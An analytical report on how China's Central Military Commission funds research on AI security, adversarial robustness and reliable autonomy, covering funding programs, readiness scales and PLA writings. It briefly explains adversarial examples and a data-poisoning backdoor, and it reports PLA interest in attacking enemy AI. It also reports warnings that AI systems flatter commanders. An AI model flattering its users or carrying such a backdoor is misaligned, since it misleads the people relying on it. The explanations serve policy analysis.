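# How China's Central Military Commission funds research on AI security and robustness

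## Which military bodies fund this research, and what counts as AI security?

The Central Military Commission (CMC) commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Xi Jinping, who leads the Chinese Communist Party, chairs it, and almost all its other members are senior generals or admirals. Formally, the Party and the state each have a CMC, but the same people sit on both and the two work as a single institution. Two parts of the CMC's large staff, the Science and Technology Commission and the Equipment Development Department, pay universities, research institutes and companies to do early-stage research on military technology. Some of the money goes to artificial intelligence, including AI meant to withstand attacks or behave reliably without a human operator.

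### Where the two organs came from

Both date from January 2016. Before then, four general departments (staff, politics, logistics and armaments) ran most of the PLA's affairs. The General Armament Department, created in 1998, handled weapons research, testing and procurement for the PLA, and also managed the ground forces' equipment. Xi abolished all four and put 15 smaller organs directly under the CMC. Wu Qian, the defence ministry's spokesman, introduced them to reporters on 11 January 2016; China Armed Forces (2016) published the exchange as *The Ministry of National Defense press conference on Central Military Commission restructuring*.

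*Central Military Commission Reforms* (Saunders, Ding and colleagues, 2019) traces how the General Armament Department's functions were divided. Research, testing and procurement oversight passed to the Equipment Development Department, while responsibility for ground force equipment went to a new army headquarters. The old department's science and technology committee became the Science and Technology Commission, which reports directly to the CMC. It kept its director, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, a physicist who had held the post since 2014.

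It is unclear whether the promotion changed much. Cheung (2019), in *Keeping Up with the Jundui*, took it as a sign that Xi was serious about advanced research. He also thought the Equipment Development Department had a better chance of managing weapons development centrally than its predecessor, which had favoured the ground forces. Cheung called these "initial speculative thoughts".

### Who does what

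According to Wu, the Equipment Development Department plans equipment development, conducts research and development, and manages procurement and information systems. He said the Science and Technology Commission would help with the strategic management of defence science, promote independent innovation and coordinate the integration of civilian and military technology.

The State Council Information Office's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, also describes the Commission's main duties. Yatsuzuka (2021), in *China's Way for an Innovation-Driven PLA*, summarises them as administering defence science and technology strategy, leading cutting-edge innovation in an organised way, and promoting military-civil fusion in science and technology. Military-civil fusion is Xi's policy of tying civilian companies and laboratories more closely to military needs. Together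 with Wu's remarks, this gives the usual division of labour, in which the Commission is responsible for frontier and basic research, and the Department plans equipment and funds the research that feeds into it.

That division is partly an inference. The list of duties doesn't mention grants, and the evidence that the Commission pays for research comes from program documents and funding notes in papers. Yatsuzuka, a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, divides the work differently. He sees the Commission's main mission as applied research related to equipment, and thinks basic and theoretical research may fall to the CMC's Military Science Research Steering Committee. The CMC set up that committee in 2017 to lead research at the PLA's own academies and universities. Yatsuzuka is tentative about this, and points out that no detailed breakdown of the committee's organisation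 is public.

The two readings may conflict less than they seem to. A committee that steers the PLA's in-house institutes could well lead on basic research there, while the Commission supports basic research outside them. The Commission's association with the basic strengthening program (基础加强计划) fits that arrangement. But this is an inference, and the organs' internal rules might set a different boundary.

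CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found that acting or unconfirmed officers apparently held many senior PLA posts, but the Equipment Development Department, at least, was still issuing rules in mid-2026.

### Other state money that looks similar

Plenty of Chinese research with military uses draws on money that the CMC does not control. The funder most easily mistaken for a military one is the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence (SASTIND), a civilian agency that oversees the defence industry and funds defence research. According to Cheung, its allocation sits outside the official defence budget. Global Times (2026), in *Chinese authorities issue joint notice...*, reports on a July 2026 ban on selling old military equipment, and lists SASTIND and the Equipment Development Department as separate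 signatories. The Ministry of Science and Technology is associated with the National Key R&D Program, which replaced two older programs, known as 863 and 973, in 2016, according to a note in *2025 Annual List of High Technology Achievement Industrialization Pilot Projects* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Cheung describes the program as by far the largest of the five plans into which the government merged its civilian science funding, and national security is among the fields it supports. Another of the five is the National Natural Science Fund, through which the National Natural Science Foundation pays for a great deal of ordinary university science. A grant from any of these three bodies is not evidence that the CMC paid for a paper, even one on a topic that may well interest the PLA, such as fooling image classifiers.

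The civilian and military sides plan research together, though that does not mean they share a budget. Cheung records that in 2017 the CMC's Science and Technology Commission and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued a joint plan for military-civil fusion that listed artificial intelligence as a field of frontier research.

The CMC's Science and Technology Commission is easily confused with the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in 2023. IGCC (2025), a University of California institute, describes the Party commission as a means of tightening control over the whole science system. In 2019, Cheung abbreviated the military commission as "CSTC", but those letters now usually stand for the Party's. It is safer to use the Chinese short forms, 军委科技委 for the military commission and 中央科技委 for the Party's.

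### Basic research, pre-research and readiness

The American definition of basic research is a convenient starting point. National Academies Press' *Budget Activity Definitions* describes such research as systematic study aimed at greater knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". A proof about why neural networks are sensitive to small changes in their inputs would qualify, but a study of the same sensitivity in a ship-recognition system probably would not, because it is aimed at a product.

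Pre-research (预研, short for 预先研究) is a later stage, in which researchers work on a technology before any specific weapon or system that would use it enters development. For example, they might develop a method for training classifiers that altered images cannot easily fool, and test it in a laboratory before any missile or drone program has adopted it. Once a drone program starts adapting the method to its own cameras, the work is no longer pre-research.

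A researcher who reports a "pre-research" grant may have had no dealings with the CMC, because SASTIND also uses the term. Its 2012 rules for pre-research in civil space technology (*民用航天技术预先研究项目管理实施细则*) cover SASTIND-approved projects that draw on civil space funds and involve new launch vehicles and satellites.

Chinese funders rate a technology's maturity using technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in use). According to *A Contrastive Study of Standard Specification for Technology Readiness Assessment* (2020), China's 2009 civilian standard took its definitions from NASA's scale, and military standards followed from 2012. One of these, the General Armament Department's *装备技术成熟度等级划分及定义* (2012), defines readiness as the degree to which a technology meets the goals of its intended use in equipment. A technology's level therefore depends on its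 intended use. The same recognition software could be at level 6 for sorting satellite photographs at a desk and at level 2 for guiding something in flight.

The military and civilian scales use the same numbers, but their descriptions of the levels differ somewhat. The table compares the first four levels in *装备预先研究技术成熟度评价标准*, an undated set of criteria for equipment pre-research, with those in *技术成熟度等级表* (2026), a summary of the civilian standard as revised in 2022.

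| Level | Equipment pre-research | Civilian standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A basic principle is clear, and theory shows that it is valid | A new idea exists in a conceptual report |
| 2 | There is a clear technology concept and an idea for its military application | The direction is worth exploring and has feasible goals and a plan |
| 3 | Analysis, simulation and laboratory experiments show that the application is feasible | Simulation results hold up in the laboratory and pass tests |
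| 4 | A component or functional module works in a laboratory environment | Key functions work in the laboratory, and others cite or adopt the results |

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most here. The military criteria class level 1 as basic research, which mainly produces reports and papers. At level 2, the researchers must have a military application in mind. A university group could work at level 1 on the mathematics of how classifiers are misled without mentioning a weapon, and its paper would look like any other in the field. By level 2, someone should have written down how the military might use the work, though not necessarily in the published paper.

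Judged by these levels, the two organs' roles also overlap. *“十三五”装备预研共用技术和领域基金项目立项评审工作规范* (2017) sets review rules for pre-research under the five-year plan for 2016 to 2020, with reviewers drawn from the Equipment Development Department's expert groups and expert pool. "Common technologies" were engineering research on problems that many kinds of equipment share, with an expected readiness of 4 to 6. "Field funds" were for what the rules call applied basic research, at level 3 or below. The Department's pre-research system therefore also covered the earliest stages, and either organ could in principle fund a theoretical paper on AI robustness. The figures may have changed since then. *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (Xinhua, 2025) reports that the revised regulations took effect on 1 March 2025.

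### Three kinds of AI research

**Adversarial robustness** is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to cause errors. For example, a classifier, which is a program that assigns labels to images, might correctly label a photograph of a truck. An attacker with access to the model can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel pushes the model towards a wrong answer, then change every pixel slightly in that direction. A person still sees a truck, but the classifier may label it a boat with high confidence.

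Researchers usually make this precise by capping how much the attacker may change. Write f for the classifier, x for the image, y for its correct label and δ for the alteration. The classifier is robust at x, within a budget ε, if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bars denote the size of the alteration δ, often measured as the largest change to any single pixel. The share of test images for which the condition holds is the model's robust accuracy. Nobody can try every possible δ, so researchers typically run the best attacks they have and count the images for which none succeeds. The resulting share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where theirs failed. A mathematical proof that no permitted δ can succeed gives a guarantee, but usually only for smaller alterations or smaller models. The definition is narrower than what an army would worry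 about, since an opponent using paint and netting is not restricted to small pixel changes.

**AI security** is the protection of AI models, their data and the systems around them against attack, theft and tampering. Altering an image to fool a model is one such attack, so adversarial robustness overlaps heavily with AI security. Other attacks target the data used to train a model. For example, an attacker could add a few hundred pictures of tanks that each have a small yellow mark to a vehicle classifier's training data, and label them all "car". The trained model would do well on ordinary test images, so its owners would see nothing wrong, but it would classify a tank with a yellow mark as a car. This is called data poisoning, and better defences against altered pixels would not necessarily catch it, because the model learned the error from its training data.

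Using AI to protect other systems is different from protecting AI itself. A neural network that detects intruders on a computer network is a security tool, but work on it does not necessarily make the neural network harder to attack. Project titles often do not make clear which kind of work a team is doing.

**Reliable autonomy** is a machine's ability to behave as intended without constant human direction, including under interference and in unfamiliar conditions. For example, a drone that loses its radio link to the operator could circle and try to reconnect, fly home, land where it is, or carry on with its task. A reliable drone does whatever its designers and commanders specified for that case, even if satellite navigation fails at the same time and the ground below looks nothing like its training data.

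Reliable autonomy is the loosest of these categories, and the one most likely to inflate any estimate of how much AI security work the CMC funds, because it covers failures with or without an attacker. A drone might lose its link because an enemy jams it or because it flies behind a hill. Engineers studied how aircraft should cope with lost signals and broken parts well before modern machine learning. Counting all of that research gives a much larger total than counting only work in which a learned model faces a deliberate attacker, though either count could reasonably be called a measure of research on dependable military AI.

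### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (ānquán) covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and a system's own faults, and "security" for protection against hostile people. In many Chinese compounds, the neighbouring word makes the meaning clear, as in 安全生产 (workplace safety) and 网络安全 (cybersecurity). But 人工智能安全 ("artificial intelligence 安全") is ambiguous. It can refer to poisoned data, stolen models, crashes of self-driving cars, or the worry that very capable AI systems might escape human control.

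Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" for the Chinese word 安全, and the choice tends to stick. Xinhua's English report on the 2025 regulations lists "safety and confidentiality issues" among the subjects covered. This probably translates 安全保密, for which "security and secrecy" would have been at least as natural. The choice matters more for an AI program. The title "AI safety" may lead a Western reader to picture research on keeping advanced systems under human control, when the work is about stopping an enemy from fooling a target-recognition model. The title "AI security" can hide work on accidents.

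More specific terms make AI security research easier to identify. 对抗样本 means adversarial examples, 投毒 means poisoning, 可靠性 means reliability, and 鲁棒性 means robustness, with 鲁棒 a transliteration of "robust". But 对抗, which means "adversarial" in machine learning, is also the standard military term for countermeasures, as in 电子对抗 (electronic warfare). A project called 智能对抗技术 could be about hardening a classifier against altered images or about jamming enemy drones.

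## Why does the Chinese military want AI that is harder to attack and more reliable?

Chinese defence writers expect AI to be very important in future wars, but many doubt that current AI would work reliably in one. The PLA calls its goal intelligentization (智能化), meaning the use of AI throughout its weapons and command systems. An opponent would try to deceive those systems, tamper with them and cut them off from their operators. Even without an attack, officers may ignore a system's advice if they can't tell when it is wrong. These are the main military reasons for wanting more secure and reliable AI, and Chinese writers have published them since at least 2020.

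### The journal articles of 2020 to 2022

In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), CSET researcher Bresnick reviewed 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022. Bresnick searched China's main academic database for AI or machine learning alongside terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", then focused on the 59 articles that discussed obstacles to building or fielding military AI. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of those, defence industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at non-PLA universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

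The way the articles were selected affects what they can show. More than half of the 130 did not discuss obstacles, so the 59 that did overrepresent authors who were worried. The search terms also lean towards nuclear strategy, which probably brought in more discussion of escalation than a search for "adversarial examples" would have. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick treated a recommendation to develop something as a sign that the author thought the PLA needed to make progress there. That seems reasonable, though people also recommend their own research areas.

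Much of the worry is about outputs that nobody can explain. Of the 20 examples of trustworthiness concerns that Bresnick lists, eight are about explainability and only two are about robustness and security. The list is illustrative, so these numbers are a rough guide at best. Some authors thought opaque algorithms would be risky in nuclear command or early warning. Others expected soldiers to use an untrustworthy system badly, or not at all.

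The authors note that adversarial examples can deceive neural networks, and that an enemy could contaminate training data until a system makes errors or becomes unusable. They argue that the more data a force holds, the harder that data is to protect. A military also can't be sure that an opponent isn't already inside its networks. One group of PLA-affiliated authors cited a 2011 cyberattack on American drones at Creech Air Force Base as evidence that even the most advanced militaries are exposed.

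Poor data is both a record-keeping problem and a security problem. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military keeps some data on paper and seldom digitises it. China also has little combat data because it has not fought a war in over four decades, and some researchers doubted that anyone could label such data credibly, since the enemy would be trying to deceive them. For example, analysts who can't tell whether a photograph shows a gun or a decoy can't reliably label it to train a classifier.

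Some authors feared that people would lose control of AI systems, and that unpredictable weapons could start or escalate a war. Some authors wanted drones to have more autonomy because jamming can break a drone's link to its ground station, but this would make the drones' reliability more important.

The authors' recommendations include:

- methods that learn from small samples, and simulated data to fill the gaps;
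- software that looks for vulnerabilities, and networks that keep working after an intrusion;
- "zero-trust" security, in which a network keeps checking users and devices instead of trusting whatever is already inside;
- shared test standards, standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles, and dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment.

Some authors wanted developers to test each component alone and then as part of a larger system, because a drone that works by itself may fail in a swarm. They also conceded that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Most of these proposals concern data, networks and testing, and Bresnick reports hardly anything about making the models themselves more robust to adversarial attacks.

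### What large language models added

Writers in the military press were already concerned about attacks on AI before most of these articles appeared. In May 2020 a contributor to PLA Daily (2020), the CMC's official newspaper, wrote that breaking into and sabotaging a potential enemy's systems is normal in war, and that algorithms built on big data are still vulnerable to poisoned data. The writer saw a prisoner's dilemma in which no major power dares to fall behind, so militaries will adopt AI whose robustness they can't guarantee. Another contributor, in PLA Daily (2021), recalled that the Allies hid their plan to land in Normandy by sending two reconnaissance planes to Calais for every one they sent to Normandy. The writer predicted that this kind of deception would also take place between machines in future.

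Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles for keywords. Articles linking AI to training data or data quality rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 in the first half of 2026. Only part of this increase came from the newspaper writing more about AI in general, because these articles also rose from about 0.9% to about 3.1% of all articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems. Articles that explicitly left the final decision to a human commander rose from 45 to 153, a smaller change as a share (4.7% to 6.1%). Keyword counts show how often the problem came up, but not how seriously anyone took it.

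By 2023, the newspaper's contributors were applying the older concerns to chatbots. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) reviewed about 370 of its articles on military theory from that year. Some contributors warned that models like ChatGPT could give only random answers on military subjects missing from their training data, and that an adversary could contaminate the data. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, concluded that the PLA understood the dangers well and was counting on AI despite them.

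Newer warnings concern faults more particular to language models. In June 2026 a PLA Daily article called flattery by AI a "severe threat" to command, as Liu (2026) reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. A model that has learned to please its users may endorse a plan the commander already favours and leave out the alternatives. An engineer at the Chengdu Aircraft Research and Design Institute has warned that models invent details of foreign aircraft, such as payload and combat radius, according to *China's J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat*, a blog post by the company MiGFlug. These problems may already have practical consequences, since the security company Recorded Future judged in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA had likely bought generative AI for intelligence work.

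*AI Empowerment of National Security* (Zhu, 2025) comes closest to a research agenda. Zhu Qichao directs a think tank on defence science strategy at the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA university most common among the affiliations of Bresnick's authors. Zhu worries about "black box" decisions, hidden biases, and groups of AI agents that behave in ways nobody predicted. Zhu calls for algorithms that people can explain and that withstand interference, and for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification.

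Zhu writes about national security as a whole, including borders, infrastructure and intelligence, so the essay is not a list of PLA requirements. Zhu also wants China to have its own chips and software frameworks, as part of what the essay calls an AI security technology ecosystem. Security in that sense includes independence from foreign suppliers, so a budget line for "AI security" could pay for work that does not make a model harder to fool.

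PLA writers have paid less steady attention to loss of control. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu (2025) went further than most. They asked whether humans could supervise an AI more capable than themselves, and argued that AI must remain under human control. Both were at the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. But the article's translator found no visible follow-on, and PLA writers moved to practical matters such as procurement and deploying DeepSeek's models. The defence ministry's position is that weapon systems must stay under human control to avoid "technological runaway", a spokesman said in Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about the Pentagon, and the remark was at least partly a criticism of the United States.

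The concerns present by 2022, which included opaque decisions, bad data and deliberate attack, have largely persisted, and language models have added new ones about flattery and invented facts. This comparison is rough because Bresnick read journals, while much of the later evidence comes from a newspaper.

### Protection, attack and trust

A single project can help protect China's own systems, find weaknesses in an opponent's, and give commanders grounds to trust a machine. Suppose a university team writes a program that looks for small changes to an image that make a classifier mistake a destroyer for a tanker. The PLA could add the altered images, correctly labelled, to the training data for its own classifier, which usually makes a model harder to fool in that way. It could try to mislead American sensors by painting similar changes onto its own destroyers. Or it could use the program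 to measure how often the classifier fails, and at what range, so that commanders know when to disregard it. The team's published paper might look much the same in each case.

PLA writers are open about wanting to attack an opponent's AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a May 2025 PLA Daily article that set out attacks on an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. In 2024, PLA researchers had listed data pollution, backdoors and adversarial attacks among the available techniques. In an exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds, one side used decoy guns and false unit signatures to make the other side's AI-assisted targeting fire at targets that weren't there. Defense One also notes that Chinese companies sell tools for testing models as a form of defence, but using them is good practice for attacking someone else's models.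 In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) expected China to include attacks on AI in its efforts to disrupt an opponent's command systems.

Trust is a separate problem, because commanders can distrust a good model or rely too heavily on a bad one. An April 2025 article in PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on AI and advised them to practise overriding it in exercises that include deception. In *PLA Watch #18*, Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) found PLA writers discussing a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors destroy confidence in AI advice and weaken the authority of the commanders who rely on it. Hardening a model against altered images would help only a little, because officers would also need to know where the model still fails.

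Some kinds of evidence would help to tell the aims apart.

| Aim | What the team would deliver | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting China's systems | A hardened model, or a defence that fits a model already in use | Tests on PLA sensors or data, with a required accuracy under attack |
| Finding an opponent's weaknesses | An attack that works on a model the team can't inspect | Imitations of foreign sensors as targets, or trials of decoys and camouflage against them |
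| Giving commanders grounds for trust | Measured failure rates, and explanations or proofs that people can check | Trials in which officers decide when to accept the machine's advice and when to override it |

A paper's technique is only limited evidence of whether the research is meant for attack or defense. A careful defender also tests models with attacks that don't require seeing inside them, because a real enemy would probably lack that access. Knowing which unit receives the results would be more informative, but a military funder has good reason not to publish that.

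### From published worry to a budget

PLA authors worry about poisoned data. Their published views are evidence of demand for research on the problem, but they don't show that the CMC pays for it. For the CMC to fund it, someone at its Science and Technology Commission or Equipment Development Department would have to share the worry, rank it above other uses for the money, and decide not to leave the problem to companies or civilian funders.

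Bresnick doesn't claim that the 59 articles influenced anyone in the PLA. Many of the authors work outside it, and those who know about secret projects would be unlikely to discuss them. Bresnick also quotes Liu Guozhi, the Commission's first director, who in 2017 called AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. The quotation shows that someone close to the funding was enthusiastic about military AI, but it isn't evidence of concern about the technology's weaknesses.

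PLA Daily is closer to the CMC, and nothing appears in it without authorisation. Lim therefore reads it as a record of positions the institution has endorsed, which may differ from what officers privately think. More than a hundred articles discussed AI and data integrity together, but Lim found none that raised the possibility that officers frightened by Xi's purges might file false reports that then become training data. The writers may have missed the problem or been unable to print it, so the published list of weaknesses could omit serious ones.

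Lim also contrasts the newspaper's insistence on human commanders with a procurement record that suggests the PLA hopes AI will compensate for weak commanders. These positions are less contradictory than Lim implies, since a commander can make the final decision and still rely heavily on software. But purchases need to be checked separately, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) does this using thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024.

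Funding, from the CMC or another source, may also have led to some of the articles. Researchers tend to write about what they already have grants to study, and 36 of the 59 articles Bresnick reviewed came from the PLA or the defence industry, whose staff might hope for more grants.

The Chinese military's own newspaper was warning about poisoned data in 2020, so it would still be odd if the military paid for no research on the problem. The published concern makes CMC funding more likely, but it doesn't show which organ pays, how much, or whether the aim is protection, attack or trust. A funding call that names adversarial examples as a topic, or a CMC grant code in a paper about them, would be much better evidence.

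## What does the Science and Technology Commission fund, and how?

The CMC Science and Technology Commission funds research through several channels. The basic strengthening program ("173") pays for early-stage science, and the innovation special zone (国防科技创新特区, "163") funds riskier ideas. Rapid-response teams run competitions and ask companies to adapt commercial technology. The subjects include military AI, but public descriptions of these channels don't mention protecting AI models from attack. The descriptions also leave out most individual topics, so the omission is only weak evidence that the Commission ignores the problem.

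Most of the detail comes from three sources, all several years old. *各类科技项目信息指南* (2022) is a research funding guide posted on a Nanchang Hangkong University website. Marcus Clay, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, described the Commission's newer schemes in The Diplomat's *The PLA's New Push for Military Technology Innovation* (2020). *Rapid Innovation with Chinese Characteristics* (De La Bruyère, 2021) collects the rapid-response teams' requests and competition notices from 2018 to 2020. None of these is an official Commission document, though whoever wrote the university guide had presumably seen the notices that funders send to universities.

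| Line | Start | Who can apply | Money and duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "173" technical field fund | Not given | Mainly projects led by researchers under 45 | 2–3 million yuan (key grants) or up to 1 million (general grants), for up to three years | Nanchang guide |
| Innovation special zone | Active by 2018 | Aimed at civilian researchers and organisations; full rules not given | Not given | Clay |
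| Rapid-response requests | April 2018 | Companies and teams with suitable commercial technology | Amounts not given; usually 6 to 12 months | de La Bruyère |
| Rapid-response challenges | December 2018 | Varies by contest | Prizes not given; one project was to run for three years | de La Bruyère |

None of the three identifies who signs a contract on the Commission's behalf.

### The basic strengthening program

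University researchers are most likely to encounter this program through its technical field fund (技术领域基金). According to the Nanchang guide, the fund supports exploratory work on new principles, concepts, methods and technologies, which roughly matches the lowest levels of the readiness scale. At 2022 exchange rates, a key grant was worth about $300,000 to $450,000, and a general grant at most about $150,000. A general grant could support a few doctoral students studying why classifiers fail, but it would not cover the cost of training a large language model from scratch.

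The guide describes a round with 403 research topics, of which 19 were on an open list, 295 (across 28 fields) were on list A, and 89 (across 14 fields) were on list B. It doesn't explain what the letters mean. In the guide's entry on civil space research, "A" means classified and "B" means open, but the technical field fund has a separate open list, so its letters must mean something else. Probably both lettered lists had restricted circulation. If so, outsiders could see fewer than 5% of the topics, and there is no reason to think those were typical.

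The guide lists military AI first among its 15 fields, though the order may not mean anything. Translation software can easily turn the Chinese term, 军事智能, into "military intelligence", but it refers to machine intelligence, not spying and analysis, which is 情报. Research on attacking or protecting AI could also fall under several other fields, such as advanced computing and software, networks and information, or simulation and evaluation.

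The guide's entry describes the rapid-response group and the fund as if they were the same thing. The rapid-response group, which looks for quick commercial solutions, accepts applications all year and handles them in batches. The fund probably doesn't accept applications year-round, since it issues hundreds of topics at once and pays for up to three years of exploratory research.

The program also includes key basic research projects (重点基础研究项目), which researchers sometimes acknowledge in papers, occasionally with a grant code that identifies the funding line. The guide doesn't cover these projects. Its "key" grants, worth 2–3 million yuan, are the larger of two grant sizes within the technical field fund, so that figure doesn't show how much a key basic research project receives.

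Researchers at Nanchang were supposed to get the fund's topics from their university's research office. For several of the Equipment Development Department's schemes, the same guide gives the address of a public procurement website. This difference might partly explain why the Department's calls are easier to find than the Commission's. The number of public calls is not good evidence that the Department funds more AI research.

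### The innovation special zone

The innovation special zone is a funding scheme rather than a physical place. Clay thought the Commission's Science and Technology Innovation Bureau sponsored it, and described it as a crucial part of the Commission's effort to bring civilian people and resources into defence research from 2018 onwards.

In April 2020 the zone asked for proposals on "spark topics" (火花课题). Proposals had to be innovative, meet basic standards of research integrity and have disruptive potential. A project had disruptive potential if it promised a technological lead, had key military applications, or could change how wars are fought. The zone also opened an office to accept proposals routinely in Beijing's Haidian district, where many of the city's universities are.

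These criteria may suit attacks on AI better than defences. A method for making an enemy's target-recognition software misread a whole column of vehicles would be easier to present as disruptive than a training method that raises a classifier's robust accuracy from 50% to 55%, even if the training method were more useful to the PLA. Reviewers might not apply the criteria so literally, however, and Clay does not list the winning projects.

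The sources disagree about who ran the zone. Clay wrote that a rapid-response group, staffed by CMC personnel and Shenzhen officials, led and managed it. The Nanchang guide instead places the group under the 173 program. De La Bruyère lists an expert group from the zone as a co-organiser of four of the rapid-response teams' six challenges, which would be odd if those teams managed the zone. The zone was more likely a Commission-wide scheme that used the teams as one of its channels. Either way, a researcher could deal with the same people under more than one program name.

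The Commission has also invited ideas without limiting them to a fixed list of topics. On 12 September 2020 it held its first open house day for defence innovation in Beijing, after accepting 755 ideas online and by post. Forty-four representatives of universities, research institutes and companies, some military and some civilian, met the Commission's leaders, who told their offices to follow up. The Commission gave priority to younger researchers, organisations from outside the traditional defence industry, and "intelligent military technologies", among other things. Clay compared the event to the US Air Force's Pitch Day, except that nobody signed a contract on the spot. The Commission planned to hold an open house every month.

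### Rapid-response teams and challenges

The Commission set up its first rapid-response team in Shenzhen in 2018, and teams in Chongqing and Dalian followed. The teams look for commercial products with military uses. A team publishes a request for a particular technology, and companies propose solutions they can deliver quickly. Of the 39 requests for which de La Bruyère gives a deadline, 29 allowed 12 months. During the Covid-19 epidemic, the teams asked for an emergency drone in five days and reusable protective clothing in 20 days.

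De La Bruyère found 57 requests. The list ends in April 2020, and 37 of the requests date from the first four months of that year. Many are for hardware, including solder paste, tempered glass and a coating to protect aircraft from bird strikes. The requests that most clearly involve AI are for software to recognise targets at sea in video, help divers identify objects, and let drones avoid obstacles or track targets. Some requests included an instruction to give priority to domestic materials, equipment and systems, and Zhu counts this kind of independence as part of AI security.

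None of the 57 titles mentions making an AI model harder to deceive. The closest is a March 2020 request for a way to take over a small drone's control link in a city, which is about defeating someone else's drone. The titles are only a few words long, however, so the full requirements for a ship-recognition system could still include tests against decoys or camouflage.

De La Bruyère noticed that the requests rarely included advanced algorithms and software, and suggested that these might be more secret, take longer to develop, or matter less to the teams. Development time seems the weakest explanation, because the teams asked for a new sonar and a modular robot within a year, and adapting existing recognition software wouldn't obviously take longer. Secrecy is more plausible, since an opponent who read a detailed request for a defence against altered images would learn which weakness the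 PLA had found.

Algorithms are more prominent in the six challenges that the teams organised between December 2018 and January 2020. One involved processing large numbers of satellite images, with the aim of running the software in orbit. Another compared how well algorithms detected and recognised ground targets in video of complicated city scenes. This tests a kind of robustness, because real streets have shadows, crowds and half-hidden objects. But the published description doesn't mention deliberate deception, and a model that handles those conditions well can still fail when someone wears a pattern designed to fool it.

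The "Ground Sentinel" challenge of January 2020 was about using AI to watch people, although its description includes the aim of developing "the AI security field". Contestants had to recognise faces, suspicious objects and dangerous behaviour in surveillance footage, and the organisers gave priority to applicants who had already supported government security systems. The original notice may have used 安防, which means security and surveillance, rather than 安全. A keyword search for "AI security" would wrongly count the challenge as research on the security of AI.

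"Range Go", a contest in which drones docked with each other in mid-air, was more relevant to reliable autonomy. The aircraft had to stay steady in turbulent air, find and follow the docking point, and avoid collisions. But the description doesn't include an opponent trying to disrupt the docking.

State-backed technology contests are common in China, and not all those with military-sounding themes are Commission programs. 中国电子信息产业发展研究院's *关于举办2026新域新质创新大赛的预通知* (2026) announced a contest with tracks for AI and for unmanned and counter-unmanned systems. The notice went to seven universities with close ties to the defence industry. A research institute and the city of Qingdao organised the contest under the industry ministry's supervision, so a prize from it would not be CMC money. The notice is still useful evidence of what civilian ministries want from these universities.

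### Funds for young scientists

Much of the Commission's outreach favours younger people, including the technical field fund, which gives preference to leaders under 45. Some Chinese scientists' biographies also list a separate talent fund for outstanding young defence scientists, the 国防科技卓越青年科学基金. The Nanchang guide does not mention this fund, so its start date, grant sizes and the Commission's role in it remain unconfirmed.

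The guide does include the similarly named 国家杰出青年科学基金, the civilian National Natural Science Foundation's award for distinguished young scholars. A large share of China's best-known scientists have held one. The two Chinese names differ by only a few characters, so readers can't reliably tell from a mention of a "national outstanding youth fund" in an English biography whether the scientist received military support.

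### Following one proposal

The technical field fund accepts applications only on topics from its lists. For example, a computer scientist at a civilian university could apply for a grant to make a drone's image classifier harder to fool only if one of the lists included a suitable topic.

Part of that process happens in military planning, far above the university. Cheung (2023), in *Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China's Defense Modernization*, describes how the PLA's strategic guidelines identify the main opponent and the kind of war to prepare for. The Equipment Development Department then writes a long-term weapons strategy, and five-year plans turn such strategies into programs. Cheung infers from how civilian ministries write their five-year plans that the Commission probably has a seat on the group that drafts the PLA's. It is unclear how officials get from those plans to a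 list of 403 topics. They may well ask researchers already working in each field, in which case an established group could help write the topic it later applies for.

The university's research office then forwards as much of the list as the university is allowed to see. If the topic is on list A or B, our computer scientist may never find out about it. If she does find out, she has to fit her idea to the topic and choose between a general and a key grant. A first proposal about training methods would probably suit a general grant, since she needs little equipment and could publish early results within a year or two.

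The review is the least documented step. The special zone has an expert group, which suggests that the Commission uses outside specialists to judge technical work, as the Equipment Development Department does. But the Nanchang guide doesn't give the fund's scoring criteria or describe the contract. In China, the university would normally sign the contract and manage the money, and either the Commission or a body acting for it might sign for the military.

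She would then have up to three years for the work. A final review presumably compares her results with the targets in the contract. If the targets are only papers and a certain accuracy on a public set of test images, she could meet them without making any PLA system more secure. If they include tests on pictures from a real drone, with someone trying to fool the classifier, the result would be much more useful to the military, and she might not be able to publish it.

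She would have to pitch the same idea differently elsewhere. For it to be funded as a spark topic, she would have to argue that it could change how wars are fought. A rapid-response team would want something that works within about a year, so she would probably need a company as a partner. Judging in the city-scene challenge was relatively transparent because the organisers ran competing algorithms on the same video. Her method might have done worse there, since training a model to resist altered images often reduces its accuracy somewhat on ordinary ones.

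### Is the Commission China's DARPA?

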